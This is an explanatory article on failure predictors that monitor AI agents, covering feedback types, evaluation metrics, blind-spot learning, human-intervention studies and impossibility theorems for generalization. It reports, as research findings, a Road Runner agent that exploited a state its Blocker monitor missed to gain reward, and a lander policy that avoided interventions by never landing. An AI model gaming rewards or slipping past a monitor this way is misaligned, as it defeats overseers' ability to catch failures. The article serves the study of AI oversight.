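# Can a failure predictor generalize to situations nobody has given feedback on?

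## What is a failure predictor, and when is a situation outside its feedback?

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely an AI agent is to make a mistake in a given situation. The agent may be a robot that clears tables, a program that handles customer requests, a language model that answers exam questions or a classifier that sorts medical images. These agents often make mistakes without any visible sign, and a timely warning lets a person stop the agent, take over or check its work. Engineers usually train the predictor on past behaviour that somebody has judged good or bad. Predicting failure is hard in situations where nobody has judged the agent's behaviour.

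Suppose the owner of a household robot has watched it attempt ten tasks, such as loading the dishwasher and wiping the table, and has noted whether each attempt succeeded. She now asks it to water the plants. Her notes don't cover that task, but a failure predictor trained on them will still estimate how likely the robot is to fail.

### The predictor and the agent it monitors

The robot runs on a policy, the rule or network that chooses an agent's actions. The failure predictor is a second function that, in the simplest case, takes a situation and returns a score. For an agent that acts over many steps, it takes everything recorded so far in the current rollout (one complete attempt at a task) and returns a new score at each step. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in robot arms, uses this second form. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera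 images and a written instruction into movements. A much smaller network takes the policy's internal signals so far and outputs a failure score. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot abandons the task or a human takes over.

The predictor never chooses a movement. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) treats such monitors as mechanisms that operate around a policy. An engineer can retrain the monitor without changing the robot's behaviour, and this can take very little compute. For example, the predictor that Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card.

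Failure predictors differ in what their scores mean. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defines its predictor as a classifier and a cut-off. The classifier gives each state a probability of being a blind spot, meaning a place where the agent errs and cannot tell so from its own inputs, and the agent asks for help when that probability is above the cut-off. Podolinsky and colleagues require only that higher scores go with failure; their score "need not be a probability in the strict sense". One of the two versions of *SAFE* adds a small amount to its score at every step, so the score can rise far above 1 during a long run. That score is not a probability, but it may still separate bad runs from good ones.

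A failure predictor is also different from a novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. The robot may load a purple plate perfectly the first time it handles one, then drop a white plate it has handled a hundred times. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain that many researchers promise methods for catching image classifiers' errors, then test only whether those methods can spot unusual pictures.

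### What each kind of feedback reveals

Feedback here means any label that records whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable. The simplest kind is the success label, which is one bit per rollout, such as whether the plates are standing in the rack. *SAFE* trains only on success labels, with no record of when a run started to go wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues add the time of the failure and its type, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress. They used an AI model to extract these from video for about one cent per failed episode, so labelling costs little once a failure has been recorded.

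A graded answer serves the same purpose for a question or a piece of office work. Grading an image classifier is mechanical, since the predicted category either matches the true one or does not. Grading a software agent takes more care. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) study a simulated airline and retail help desk where a program checks the final state of the database and ignores what the agent wrote to the customer. This matters because of what they call silent failures, in which the agent stops before finishing the task, raises no error and ends with a fluent message. A grader who read only the conversation could easily mark such a run as a success.

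Corrections come from an overseer who watches the run and steps in. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat an interruption as a sign that the agent's action was unacceptable at that point, and no interruption as a sign that it was acceptable. The labels therefore describe the agent's own behaviour in states it reached by itself, which is what a failure predictor needs. Their accuracy depends on the overseer's attention, because an unacceptable action that the overseer misses is labelled acceptable.

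In a demonstration, a person does the task while the agent observes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines this as a reference for optimal behaviour that does not depend on any particular run of the agent, whereas a correction improves on a specific flawed run. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that demonstrations typically span a whole episode and corrections only a few steps. But demonstrations are less informative about the agent's errors. If the owner loads the plates first and the robot would have started with the glasses, the difference may be a mistake or a harmless preference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action mismatch noise. They have the person review each difference afterwards and decide whether it was a mistake, which uses up some of the labour that the demonstration saved.

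### Three meanings of "unseen"

A situation is unseen for a failure predictor when the predictor's training data contain no feedback from that situation. Researchers use "unseen" to mean at least three different things.

The mildest kind of new situation is a new state within a familiar task. For example, the owner may have labelled many dishwasher runs, but none with a bowl upside down at the back of the counter. Strictly speaking, almost every state a robot encounters is new in this sense, since no two camera images match pixel for pixel. To test how well a predictor handles new states, researchers leave some rollouts of the training tasks out of its training data; Podolinsky and colleagues leave out a tenth. These rollouts still come from the same source as the training runs.

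The next case is a new task, or for a language model a new subject, as when a predictor trained on graded history answers is used on law. *SAFE* tests this by training on seven of the ten simulated manipulation tasks in LIBERO-10 and withholding the other three. Podolinsky and colleagues sort new tasks into three levels of novelty. In the easiest split, the withheld task may share its skill, type of object and layout with tasks in training. In the middle split, the components are familiar but their combination is new. In the hardest, training leaves out an entire skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. Watering plants would be an easy or a hard case depending on whether the robot had ever poured anything.

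The last meaning is a new condition or a new kind of error while the task stays the same. For example, the owner moves to a house where the kitchen has dim yellow light, or a robot whose labelled failures were all dropped objects starts freezing halfway through the task instead. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a new condition by repeating the same five tasks from the same stored starting positions and changing only what the robot sees. It sets the alarm threshold from unaltered runs. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that can change what the robot should do without changing the camera image, including an object's weight, its fragility and the friction of a surface.

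The studies mix these meanings. Gao and colleagues call the measurement of generalization "the Wild West of modern robotics", where each paper uses its own tests. They define a task by its starting situations, its instruction and its criterion of success, so putting a different lamp over the same table makes a new task. In the experiments with altered visuals, the same change counts as a new condition of the same task. To interpret a good result on "unseen tasks", a reader needs to know what the researchers withheld and how similar the training data was to it.

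Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. A new state can appear without a shift, as the bowl did, but a new task or condition nearly always involves one. For classifiers, Jaeger and colleagues separate shifts that leave the correct answer among the known categories from shifts that do not. A program trained to tell apes from bears can still be right about an unfamiliar breed of ape, but any category it picks for a meerkat will be wrong. The meerkat is an unusual case, because an input being new doesn't normally guarantee failure.

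### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

Suppose the robot makes 100 new attempts at its ten familiar tasks, and 20 of the attempts fail. The predictor gives each attempt one of four scores. The robot then makes 100 attempts at an eleventh task. The pattern of failures is the same, but every score is a quarter of what it was before.

| Attempts | Failures | Successes | Score on familiar tasks | Score on the new task |
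|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 4 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank failures above successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The familiar tasks give 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the failure scores higher in the equivalent of 1,400 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Chance would give 0.5.

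To turn the ranking into alarms, the owner needs a threshold, say 0.40. Thirty attempts reach it, 16 failures and 14 successes. The miss rate, the share of failures without an alarm, is 4 in 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate, the share of successes with an alarm, is 14 in 80, or 17.5%. If the robot hands the task over whenever the alarm sounds, the predictor is being used for selective classification, which means answering some cases and declining the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the robot keeps, here 70%. Selective risk is the failure rate among those cases, 4 in 70, or about 6%, compared with 20% without a predictor.

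If the owner keeps the threshold at 0.40 for the eleventh task, the alarm never sounds because no score reaches it. The miss rate is 100%, and selective risk is back at 20%. The AUROC is still 0.875, because the order of the attempts has not changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would fix the problem, but the owner can find that value only if she has labelled attempts at the new task or some other reliable knowledge of how the scores moved. Conformal calibration has the same limitation. It sets a threshold from held-out scores to bound one error rate, and the bound depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

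The predicted probabilities are also wrong on the new task. A predictor is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that attempts with a score of 0.40 fail 40% of the time. The scores on the familiar tasks are exactly calibrated, but on the new task, attempts with a score of 0.20 fail 80% of the time. A predictor can also be calibrated without being able to rank attempts. One that assigned 0.20 to every attempt would match the overall failure rate exactly but could not distinguish between them.

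Medical risk models can also rank patients well while giving inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every risk estimate of an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUROC, but would put even women at extreme risk below the cut-off for advanced surgery. *Calibration* (2019), by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, compares two heart disease models that ranked British patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual cut-off of 20% risk, 110 of every 1,000 men qualified for treatment under the first model and 206 under the second, because the second overestimated risk.

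With labels from the new setting, wrong probabilities are easier to fix than a wrong ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores can calibrate the probabilities, but it cannot move a failure above a success that outranks it. They also note that distribution shift typically damages ranking and calibration together, so the table describes a relatively easy case, in which only the scale of the scores changed.

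Even when a predictor's error rates stay the same, the chance that an alarm is a true failure depends on how often the agent fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to express this chance as πd / (πd + (1 − π)a), where π is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and a is the false-alarm rate. For the familiar tasks at a threshold of 0.40, this gives 53%. If the robot failed only 2% of the time, with the same d and a, it would give 9%. Naagarajan and Streif likewise conclude that when software agents rarely fail, few of the alerts are real, so they would use such a monitor to decide which runs to review first and not as a substitute for review.

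### Where labels are missing

Agents tend to perform worst in situations with the least feedback. *SAFE* cites evaluations in which vision-language-action models succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks from their training and 30–60% of the time on others. A predictor whose average estimate stayed at the 10–20% failure rate of the training tasks would understate the 40–70% failure rate on new tasks by at least a factor of two.

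Gathering labels for every new task would solve this, but *SAFE* calls doing so impractical for a general-purpose robot. Causing failures on purpose would often endanger the robot and whatever is near it, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes. Software agents can fail in a test without breaking anything, but Naagarajan and Streif observe that a monitor in live use typically has no failure labels. Once the owner has watched the robot water the plants fifty times and recorded each result, she also has much less need of a predictor for that task.

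## Can an agent's blind spots be learned from limited human feedback?

If labels are scarcest where the agent is most likely to fail, a failure predictor has to generalize from the few it has. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 for agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. They showed that a predictor can learn an agent's blind spots from limited feedback, at least in two small computer games. How well it learned depended heavily on how the overseer gave the feedback.

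### The ambulance

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car treats an ambulance like any other vehicle and confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help. Retraining on real roads would not solve the problem either, because a policy that cannot tell two situations apart must respond to both the same way. The researchers therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict where the car should ask for help.

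Their definition of a blind spot starts from the agent's limited view. Many real situations, s_real, can look to the agent like a single state, s_sim. The agent responds with the action that its policy learned in the simulator, π_sim(s_sim). An overseer who sees the real situation judges that action: A(s_real, a) equals 1 if action a is unacceptable there and 0 if it is acceptable. The state s_sim is a blind spot when

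A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that looks like s_sim.

One ambulance among a hundred similar-looking vehicles is enough.

Under this definition, a single objection from the overseer establishes that a state is a blind spot, but a state approved ten times may still be one, because the ambulance may not have come along yet. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise, and it affects every type of feedback they study. Action mismatch noise, which comes from harmless differences between a demonstration and the agent's own choices, instead marks safe states as blind spots.

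### From noisy labels to a predictor

The pipeline first combines all the labels for each state into one estimate of the probability that the state is a blind spot. It uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often observers err when nobody knows the right answers. The algorithm starts with the average label in each state and uses these averages to estimate what share of states are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe states receive each label. It then uses those estimates to recompute the probability that each state is a blind spot, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

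Suppose it has estimated that 10% of states are blind spots, and that the overseer objects on a quarter of visits to a blind spot and never in a safe state. After n approvals and no objections, the probability that a state is a blind spot is

0.1 × 0.75ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.75ⁿ + 0.9).

That comes to 2.6% after five approvals and 0.6% after ten. It never reaches zero, whereas a single objection raises it to 100%.

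These estimates cover only the states that the overseer labelled. To predict blind spots in other states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features the agent can observe. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could get most states right by labelling every state safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until they are as numerous as the safe ones. This makes the forest predict blind spots too often, so they hold back 30% of the data and choose the threshold at which the share of predicted blind spots matches the share in the training data.

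### Where the feedback falls

In the first game, Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It observes only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. In the version that stands in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit but cannot see which fruit is bad, and it loses 100 points if it stands directly under one.

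The overseer was also a program, with access to the value of every action in the "real" version. Its strict form accepted only the best action, while its lenient form accepted all but the worst 5% of possible mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared demonstrations and corrections with labels for randomly chosen states, which they consider unrealistic for a human overseer but useful as a benchmark. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of blind spots the predictor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

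| Feedback | Strict overseer, seen states | Strict, unseen | Lenient overseer, seen states | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, verdict on the agent's action | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, comparison with the overseer's action | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, with later review of differences | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, without review | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
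| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With the strict overseer, labels on random states give almost perfect predictions, while demonstrations and corrections score below 0.5 even on states that the overseer has labelled. Scores drop by at most 0.023 from seen to unseen states, but they are about 0.5 lower when demonstrations or corrections replace labels on random states. With the lenient overseer, the drop from seen to unseen states is 0.125 for random labels and 0.116 for corrections, which is still smaller than the gap of 0.18 to 0.19 between those two types of feedback. In this game, which states receive feedback matters more than whether the predictor has seen a particular state before.

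A demonstrator who plays well avoids bad fruit, so demonstrations provide few labels from the places where the agent gets into trouble. Corrections follow the agent's own path and provide labels closer to the danger, but only if the overseer lets the agent get that far. Because a strict overseer redirects the agent at its first deviation, strict corrections cover much the same states as demonstrations.

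Some of the gap may come from the test states themselves, because each type of feedback leads to a different set of seen states and F1 tends to be lower where blind spots are rarer. This could also be why lenient demonstrations score better on unseen states than on seen ones.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues explained in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) that corrections also leave a gap, because an overseer who steers the agent away from danger prevents it from collecting labels there. When the agent later began a round of the game Catcher close to a blind spot, its predictor gave no useful warning. To fill the gap, the researchers estimated how the game moves from one state to the next and passed each "unacceptable" label on to the states where the agent would have ended up. This worked about as well as letting the agent walk into danger to collect the labels.

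### Using the predictor to ask for help

The second game is a version of FlappyBird, in which a bird has to fly between pipes. Some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near one, but it cannot observe what a pipe is made of. Whenever the predictor flags a state, the agent queries the overseer for an action.

| When the agent asks | Reward, strict overseer | How often it asks | Reward, lenient overseer | How often it asks |
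|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Predictor trained on corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Predictor trained on demonstrations without review | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Predictor trained on demonstrations with review | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

A predictor trained on lenient corrections closes 58% of the performance gap between never asking for help and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. But with reviewed demonstrations and a lenient overseer, the agent does worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrations showed the bird flying low from the start. When the lenient overseer reviewed the agent's different choices in those early states, it judged them acceptable, as each one was on its own. The predictor therefore treated the early states as safe, and the agent flew high without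 asking. The labels from unreviewed demonstrations were less accurate, but their false alarms made the agent ask for help early, which prevented this failure.

The 2020 extension found a similar conflict in Catcher between predicting blind spots well and acting well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the perfect demonstrator with one who chose randomly among acceptable actions. This raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.96, but the agent's reward dropped from 44.9 to −9.7. The pipeline had underestimated how common blind spots were and set the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. Using a third of the labels for perfect demonstrations, solely to estimate how common blind spots were, led to much better rewards. These results used 50,000 labels, which is a lot of feedback for a game that the agent describes with three numbers.

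### What the agent has to be able to see

As the 2018 paper states openly, the method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe. The car has no concept of an ambulance, but it may detect a vehicle's size and colour. If most ambulances are large and white, the predictor can learn to flag large white vehicles as possible blind spots.

In Catcher, the designers built this correlation into the game. The agent cannot tell bad fruit from good, but it can see where a fruit is, and bad fruit falls only on the right. The predictor can therefore learn a lot about the right half from a few labels there. If bad fruit began to fall on the left after labelling ended, the labels would give the predictor no basis for raising an alarm.

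The unseen states in the table are also a mild test, because they are new combinations of the same three numbers, in the same game with the same rules and overseer. The experiment shows that a predictor can fill in gaps within a familiar task, but it provides no evidence about new tasks or conditions.

In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues considered an agent that perceives many features but has learned to ignore those that never mattered in its simulator. Their method looks for ignored features that help to predict what a human does, and counts a disagreement between human and agent as an agent blind spot only where such a feature is present. This filters out irrelevant novelties, such as trees of a different colour, which a novelty detector would flag. The researchers also no longer assumed that the human overseer was perfect, so the system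 trains one blind-spot predictor for the human and one for the agent, and gives control to whichever seems safer. The predictors still depend on the available features correlating with the blind spots, and the researchers expect them to be better when that correlation is stronger.

### A blocker that learned from human interventions

The overseers in the 2018 and 2020 experiments were programs. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) had already used human overseers, although they were just two of its authors. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched an agent play an Atari game at reduced speed and blocked any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to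 avoid misses.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each. The Pong Blocker was just as reliable with agents it had never monitored, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But the concept it had to learn was very simple, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough.

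The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Avoiding deaths was harder there because an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

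Although the game had not changed, the agent's search for reward led it to a state where the Blocker was wrong, and the reward then encouraged it to return. A predictor that can stop an agent faces this problem whenever the agent is still learning, so its task is harder than a test on randomly withheld states would suggest.

Labeling mistakes caused some of the trouble, in addition to missing feedback. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. Average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This was a large improvement but still short of the goal of no catastrophes.

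In the paper, the human time needed is the time per label multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes required. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Examples take longer to collect as the agent improves, because it fails less often. Once it has learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

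### Interventions by real people in 2026

More recent studies use feedback from many more people and cast doubt on how earlier work interpreted such feedback. The 2018 study treated an interruption as a judgment of the agent's latest action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot arm and recorded about 200,000 steps. The gap in value between the robot's action and the best available action was almost the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over a series of steps. A predictor that attributes an interruption to the last action alone is therefore likely to learn the wrong cause.

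The absence of an interruption is equally hard to interpret. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose overseer stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only to avoid interruptions stayed away from the ground altogether. A failure predictor trained on the same labels would presumably rate this behaviour as safe, even though the policy fails to land. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative when all the policies that minimize them perform about equally well at the task. This is true when an overseer objects to every wrong action, but not when the overseer prevents only a particular kind of crash.

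People also intervene for reasons other than error. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they completed 400 tasks together with an agent that operates websites. Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, but also to express preferences they had left out of their instructions, such as a brand of toothpaste. One group never intervened. The best model for predicting interventions reached an F1 score of 0.302, while a rule that predicts an intervention at every step scores 0.257. The test runs came from the same group of users as the training runs, so even this small advantage is little evidence of how well the model would work for new people.

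In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used models to predict whether a driver would take back control from a driver-assistance system within the next three seconds, and tested them on 20 drivers who were absent from the training data. They measured average precision, on which random guessing scores the share of positive cases (the base rate). One model scored 0.478 against a base rate of 0.120, but its inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it was often detecting a takeover that had already begun. When Wang and colleagues withheld those signals and ended each recording at least one second before the driver acted, the score fell to 0.056 against a base rate of 0.035. At one false alarm per hour, no model anticipated more than 2% of takeovers.

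The signal may be stronger in narrowly defined situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing in on something ahead, 308 of which ended with the assistance disengaging. The analysis excludes the driver's inputs from the predictors and uses different drivers for training and testing. Takeovers were more likely when the urgency of the approach exceeded the level at which a driver would be expected to respond. This statistical association covers one type of situation and does not show a general ability to predict failures.

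In 2018 the goal was a predictor that would tell an unchanged agent when to ask for help. By contrast, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to take over most of the overseer's work while a robot is learning. The model adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, giving less weight to shortfalls close to the goal. When the total is high, a recovery policy steers the robot back to a promising state. Across five real manipulation tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues counted these interventions while the robot trained on those same tasks, so the result measures saved labour, not accuracy on a task without feedback. In the successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the intervention model keeps learning alongside the policy, with a human as a backstop. This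 could reduce failures like the one in Road Runner, where the Blocker stayed fixed while the agent kept changing.

Carmakers can now collect such feedback on public roads. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai to retrain the driving model itself. Ramakrishnan and colleagues advised against retraining an agent that cannot tell two situations apart, but a model with rich sensor data may well be able to distinguish an ambulance from a van. Retraining makes failure prediction harder, however, because it changes where the agent makes mistakes, so some labels collected before an update will be wrong for the new model.

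## Why can labels from one region not settle what happens in another?

A better learning algorithm would not have prepared the Catcher predictor for bad fruit on the left of the screen. Labels are evidence about unlabelled situations only if the two are connected, and the labels alone cannot establish that connection.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose the owner of the household robot watches it only during the day. She labels 1,000 attempts, 5% of which fail, and wants to know how often the robot will fail at night. She could get exactly the same daytime results in world A, where the robot never fails at night, and in world B, where it always does.

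The labels are the same in both worlds, so any method that computes an estimate from them gives the same estimate, e, in both. That estimate is off by e in world A and by 1 − e in world B. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percentage points or more. An estimate of 50% is off by exactly 50 points in both worlds. Randomizing the estimate doesn't help, because its probability distribution is the same in both worlds and the average errors still add up to 1.

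A million more daytime labels would not distinguish the two worlds, and neither would unlabelled pictures of the kitchen at night if they look the same in both. The argument also applies to ranking. Suppose half of the night-time attempts fail in each world, but the ones that fail in one world succeed in the other. A predictor with a night-time AUROC of 0.8 in one world then has an AUROC of 0.2 in the other, so no method can guarantee better-than-chance ranking at night.

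Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into theorems. Their learner receives labelled examples from a source (here, the day) and unlabelled examples from a target (the night). They examined three assumptions that people often make about the two:

- Covariate shift: an input has the same probability of each label in the source and the target.
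- Similar inputs: the distance d between the two input distributions is small, as measured by the regions that the learner's rules can pick out.
- A shared rule: some rule available to the learner has low error in both settings. The smallest achievable sum of its two errors is λ.

They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are not enough. In one of their constructions, it is as if the owner checked on the robot only in odd-numbered minutes, found that it always succeeded, and then used it only in even-numbered minutes. The two sets of minutes are spread across the day in the same way, so d is tiny. They have no minute in common, so covariate shift holds automatically. But the labels are compatible with the robot always succeeding in even minutes or always failing in them. For any learner and any number of examples, in one of these two cases the learner has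 an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

We know enough about robots and clocks to expect that a robot's behavior won't depend on whether the minute is odd or even, but the labels don't contain that knowledge.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are sufficient together. For any rule h that the learner can choose,

|target error of h − source error of h| ≤ λ + d.

An engineer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but to estimate λ she needs labels from the target.

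### Estimating an error rate without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that predicting how often an existing agent will be wrong is, in general, no easier than learning the task again. This holds even if we know the source distribution perfectly and also know the distribution of target inputs. Unless something restricts which classifier we have to assess, we can identify its target accuracy if and only if our assumptions leave just one possibility for p_target(y | x), the probability of each label y given each input x.

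Suppose 20% of the robot's labelled attempts fail, and its arm trembles in 80% of failures and 20% of successes. In a new home, the owner notices trembling in half of the attempts but doesn't record which ones fail. How often does the robot fail there?

If attempts with trembling are as likely to fail as before, and so are attempts without it, the shift is called covariate shift and the answer is about 28%. If instead failures and successes each look the way they used to and only their proportions have changed, it is called label shift and the answer is 50%. Both answers fit everything the owner has seen. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that any method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

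If the owner cannot predict errors at night, she might at least want the robot to recognize that night is unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a novelty detector can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They call the problem learnable if, as training data grow, a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and new inputs under consideration. No algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed, because familiar and new inputs can then overlap. For many common types of model, it is impossible even when the inputs don't overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap may be either new or a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet.

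The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. It also identifies conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) adds that a guaranteed minimum distance between familiar and new inputs is enough, although a lack of overlap alone is not. In the kitchen, a light sensor would detect the unfamiliar conditions, but only because somebody knew in advance to look for darkness. The owner still could not use it to determine whether she lives in world A or world B.

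### When the deciding feature is missing

Labelling some attempts at night would have solved the owner's problem so far, but it isn't always enough. Suppose that at night the robot drops every wet glass and no dry one, half of the glasses are wet, and its camera can't show which. Even with 10,000 night-time labels, the best possible predictor scores every attempt 0.5, which is calibrated but useless for ranking. The robot needs a moisture sensor, just as the car in the ambulance example needed some visible sign of an ambulance.

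A missing feature also makes it harder to transfer what the labels did reveal. In another home, 90% of the glasses may be wet, so the failure rate is 90% even though the camera images look the same as before. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) makes the general point that if inputs carry no information about outcomes, the outcomes can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A penalty can make an algorithm prefer one explanation over another, but it "cannot supply the missing information".

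Sometimes the sensor records the feature but the network discards it. Engineers may train a network to represent source and target inputs in the same way, hoping that what it learned in the source will carry over to the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that the usual theoretical case for this ignores the information lost in the process. If the camera picks up droplets on a glass but the robot's policy has learned to filter them out, a predictor that reads only the policy's internal features has no more information about the moisture than one without a moisture sensor.

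### Reweighting

Now suppose the owner does have a few labels from the night. If she knows how common each kind of situation is among her labels and in use, she can count the underrepresented ones more heavily:

failure rate in use = average over labelled attempts of w(x) × (1 if the attempt failed, 0 if not), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_labels(x).

The weight w(x) is called a density ratio. The formula is correct under two conditions, overlap and covariate shift. Overlap means that every situation that occurs in use has some chance of appearing among the labels. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) adopts both conditions and notes that the error rate in the target cannot be estimated without further assumptions.

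Suppose 1% of the owner's 1,000 labels come from the night, but the robot will do half of its work then.

| | Labels | Share of labels | Share of use | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 990 | 99% | 50% | 0.505 |
| Night | 10 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

One night-time label now counts as much as 99 daytime labels. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of roughly how many equally weighted labels would give the same precision. Here it is 1,000² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²), or about 40. If 5% of daytime attempts and two of the ten night-time attempts failed, the estimated failure rate is 12.5%. With one more failure at night, it would have been 17.5%.

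With no night-time labels, the weight for the night is 0.5 divided by 0, which is undefined. A program that weights only the labels it has may still return a number, but that number will be the daytime failure rate.

Reweighting can also make a predictor worse. Suppose, adapting a pair of examples from Ben-David and colleagues, that the owner's labels are spread evenly from bright daylight to complete darkness outside. The robot succeeds in the lightest 70%, fails in the next 20% as dusk falls, and succeeds again in the darkest 10% because somebody has switched on the lamp by then. Her predictor uses a single cut-off, predicting success on the lighter side and failure on the darker side. Fitted to all the labels, it puts the cut-off at 70% and wrongly predicts failure in the darkest 10%.

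The robot then moves to a home where it operates only in the darkest conditions. Reweighting discards the labels from brighter conditions, so the predictor now predicts success. This changes the predictor from always wrong to always right if the new home has a lamp, and does the reverse if it doesn't. The owner's labels and her unlabelled measurements of darkness are the same in both cases.

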